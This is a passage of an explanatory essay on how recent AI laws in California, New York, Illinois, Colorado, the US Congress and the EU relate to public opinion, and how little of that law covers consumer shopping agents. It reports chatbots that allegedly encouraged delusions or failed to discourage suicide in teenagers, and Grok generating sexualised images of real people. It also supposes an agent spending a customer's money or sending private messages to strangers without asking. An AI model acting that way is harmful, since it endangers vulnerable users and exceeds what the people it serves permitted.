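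Concern about AI in Pew's national polls hardly changed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53, so public opinion can't explain why he decided differently. The difference was in the bills' requirements. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, which companies could accept more easily than the duties in SB 1047. Public opinion may have kept legislators working on the issue after the veto, but experts and companies had more influence on what the law contains.

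New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. New York regulated AI, as most voters wanted, but the governor weakened the law late in the process, when the public was paying little attention.

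Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028. The audits resemble the independent standards that 86% of Americans supported in a Quinnipiac poll, but the poll took place two months after the signing, so it can't have prompted the law. The match shows that legislators and the public wanted similar things. Showing that one led to the other would require bill sponsors' records, or evidence that legislators' votes varied with opinion in their districts.

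### When the law moved the other way

The European Union delayed rules that its citizens seem to support. Its AI Act puts special duties on *high-risk* systems, including those employers use to choose staff and banks use to assess borrowers. Companies would have had to start complying in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the deadlines to December 2027 and, for AI built into products such as medical devices, August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

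In a survey for the European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), 84% of Europeans said that AI needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency at work. The delayed duties are partly meant to provide this protection. But more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the technical standards for complying with the duties were late. The delay also fitted the Commission's wider effort to make European business more competitive.

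Yet the same amendment added a new ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people. The Commission's original proposal, published in November 2025, did not include the ban. Two months later, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused an international scandal by producing sexualised images of real people at users' request. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, a year before the earliest of the delayed duties. Both decisions fit Culpepper's theory unusually well, because the same institutions, in the same law, were strict on the subject that people had heard about and lenient on the one that received little public attention.

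In the United States, Republicans kept trying to block state AI laws after losing the Senate vote. This is called *preemption*, which means that federal law overrides state law. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a new attempt in Congress that November. When it failed, President Trump acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out what followed:

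- On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, proposed a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way where they conflict with federal regulation.

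None of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state's law. States also kept legislating after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following summer.

Colorado retreated from its 2024 law on AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, which was the broadest passed by any state. The Justice Department and xAI sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people. EPIC objected that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already delayed it once.

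### Where preemption stands now

By the end of November 2026, Congress had still not passed a law overriding state AI rules. The leading bill became less restrictive of states during the year. In June, its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would instead bar states from putting new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

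On 19 November, 16 days after the elections, Trahan published an outline for "floor preemption", under which federal rules would be a minimum and states could keep any law that protected people more. California's and Illinois's laws could survive if they were stricter than the federal bill, although someone would have to decide what counts as stricter.

Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. This puts them in a better position to insist on a floor, but Trump can veto what they pass. If they succeed, AI law will have moved towards public opinion because of an election that voters decided mostly on prices, corruption and the war in Iran, with opinion about AI playing little part.

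### From a death to a lawsuit to a law

Rules on chatbots and children have come faster than most AI law, and their causes are easier to trace. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In January 2025 a California senator introduced SB 243, a bill on *companion chatbots*, which people use for company. Garcia campaigned for the bill.

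While California legislators were considering SB 243, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April 2025 sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Newsom signed the bill that October. It requires companies to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to send users they know to be children a reminder every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

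This is the best example in AI law of a prominent failure leading to a rule. Supporters named the people who had died, the bill addressed the failures the families described, and it passed within a year. General distrust can't explain the timing, because it had been high since 2023. The industry still avoided the rule it disliked most, despite the issue's prominence and the grieving parents on the other side. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots unless companies could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms.

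State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, joined later. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

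These suits could produce rules without a vote in any legislature. If OpenAI settles, it might have to accept conditions on how it designs and advertises ChatGPT, and other companies might adopt the same conditions to avoid being sued. The same legal argument would work against a company that advertised an agent as safe while knowing that it sent private messages to strangers. So far, though, the suits concern what a chatbot told people, and none is about actions an agent took for a user.

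### How little of this law covers consumer agents

A company could obey nearly all the recent laws described here and still let its agent spend a customer's money without asking first. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 deal with developers of the most powerful models and with severe harms, such as help with making weapons. They apply to some companies that sell agents, but they don't regulate an agent's purchases or emails. The EU's high-risk duties would cover an agent that screened job applicants, but usually not one that bought groceries.

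| Law or guidance | Main subject | Effect on a shopping agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Severe risks from the most powerful models | Safety plans and incident reports from some developers; nothing on purchases |
| SB 243 (California) | Companion chatbots, especially for children | Possibly some duties if people also use the agent for company |
| High-risk duties (EU) | AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions | Usually none |
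| AB 316 (California) | Lawsuits over harm that AI causes | A company can't escape blame by arguing that the AI acted by itself |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (most US states) | Contracts made through software | Purchases can bind the buyer even if nobody reviewed them |
| Agentic AI framework (Singapore) | Organisations that use agents | Recommends human approval at important points; voluntary |

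The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is the closest thing to an American statute on agents. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and it lets such programs form contracts. It also lets people cancel some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. It does not clearly protect them if their own agent orders the wrong quantity.

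California's AB 316 took effect in January 2026. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI agent, the company that made the agent can't defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The person suing would still have to prove the rest of the case, and few people would do that over a loss as small as a hotel booking.

Governments and regulators have issued guidance specifically for today's agents, but it creates few new duties. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, such as those that are hard to undo. The British regulators' joint statement on agents explains how existing law applies to them. In the United States, the government's standards agency, NIST, began work in early 2026 on standards for agents' security and identity.

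California regulates robotaxis much more strictly, by requiring permits for them. The permit system predates the recent rise in concern about AI and exists because states have long licensed drivers and vehicles.

Culpepper's theory plausibly explains the gap. Rules on refunds and approval steps are technical, and no failure of a shopping agent has become as well known as the deaths that led to SB 243. There are also simpler explanations. Muse is only a few months old, agents still place few orders, and legislators may reasonably think that consumer law already covers most of the harm. The FRONTIER Act would still let states act later, because it would keep their general laws and their rules for businesses that deploy AI.

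The public might support such rules if someone proposed them. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and fewer than 6% disagreed. But no major poll has asked whether the law should require an agent to get approval before it spends money.

### Whether regulation could speed adoption

Supporters of regulation often argue that it would help companies, because people will use AI more once they believe that someone is checking it. If they are right, distrust could lead to laws that speed deployment. The argument is plausible for payments, where American law limits what a cardholder owes for fraudulent credit card charges to $50. A shopper can therefore type her card number into an unfamiliar website without risking her savings. A similar rule for agents' mistakes would reduce both the risk of delegating to them and the fear of doing so.

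In the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 70% of respondents considered AI regulation necessary, and most said they would be more willing to trust AI systems with safeguards such as independent checks. But these are stated attitudes about hypothetical rules, and people who want regulation on other grounds have little reason to say it wouldn't reassure them.

The best evidence from a real law concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's strict privacy law, which took effect in May 2018, and it is discouraging. In *Did the GDPR Increase Trust in Data Collectors?*, Bauer and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same people in Germany before and after that date and ran an experiment in which some people received information about the law. Neither method showed that the law had increased trust in the organisations that collect data.

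The GDPR may be a poor guide to how a law on agents would affect trust. Most people experienced it as a series of consent notices, whereas a law on agents could entitle them to a refund for a wrongly booked flight, which is easy to understand and worth money. Comparisons between countries don't settle whether regulation raises trust either. The EU has the world's most comprehensive AI law, yet Germans in Edelman's survey trusted AI only slightly more than Americans did. Singaporeans have far more trust in their government as a regulator, but it has relied heavily on voluntary guidance, so they may trust the regulator more than any particular rule.

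A rule's content would probably matter more than its existence. A law that made agents ask before every action could even reduce trust, since people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment trusted an agent more when it asked only about risky messages. A refund rule would avoid that problem, but companies or banks would have to pay for agents' mistakes and might respond by letting agents do less.

Legislators could test whether a refund rule leads people to delegate more purchases to AI agents by introducing it in some states before others. If people in the states with the rule began to delegate more purchases to the same agents, and people in neighbouring states did not, the rule would be the likely reason. Payment companies such as Stripe already hold most of the records needed for this comparison.
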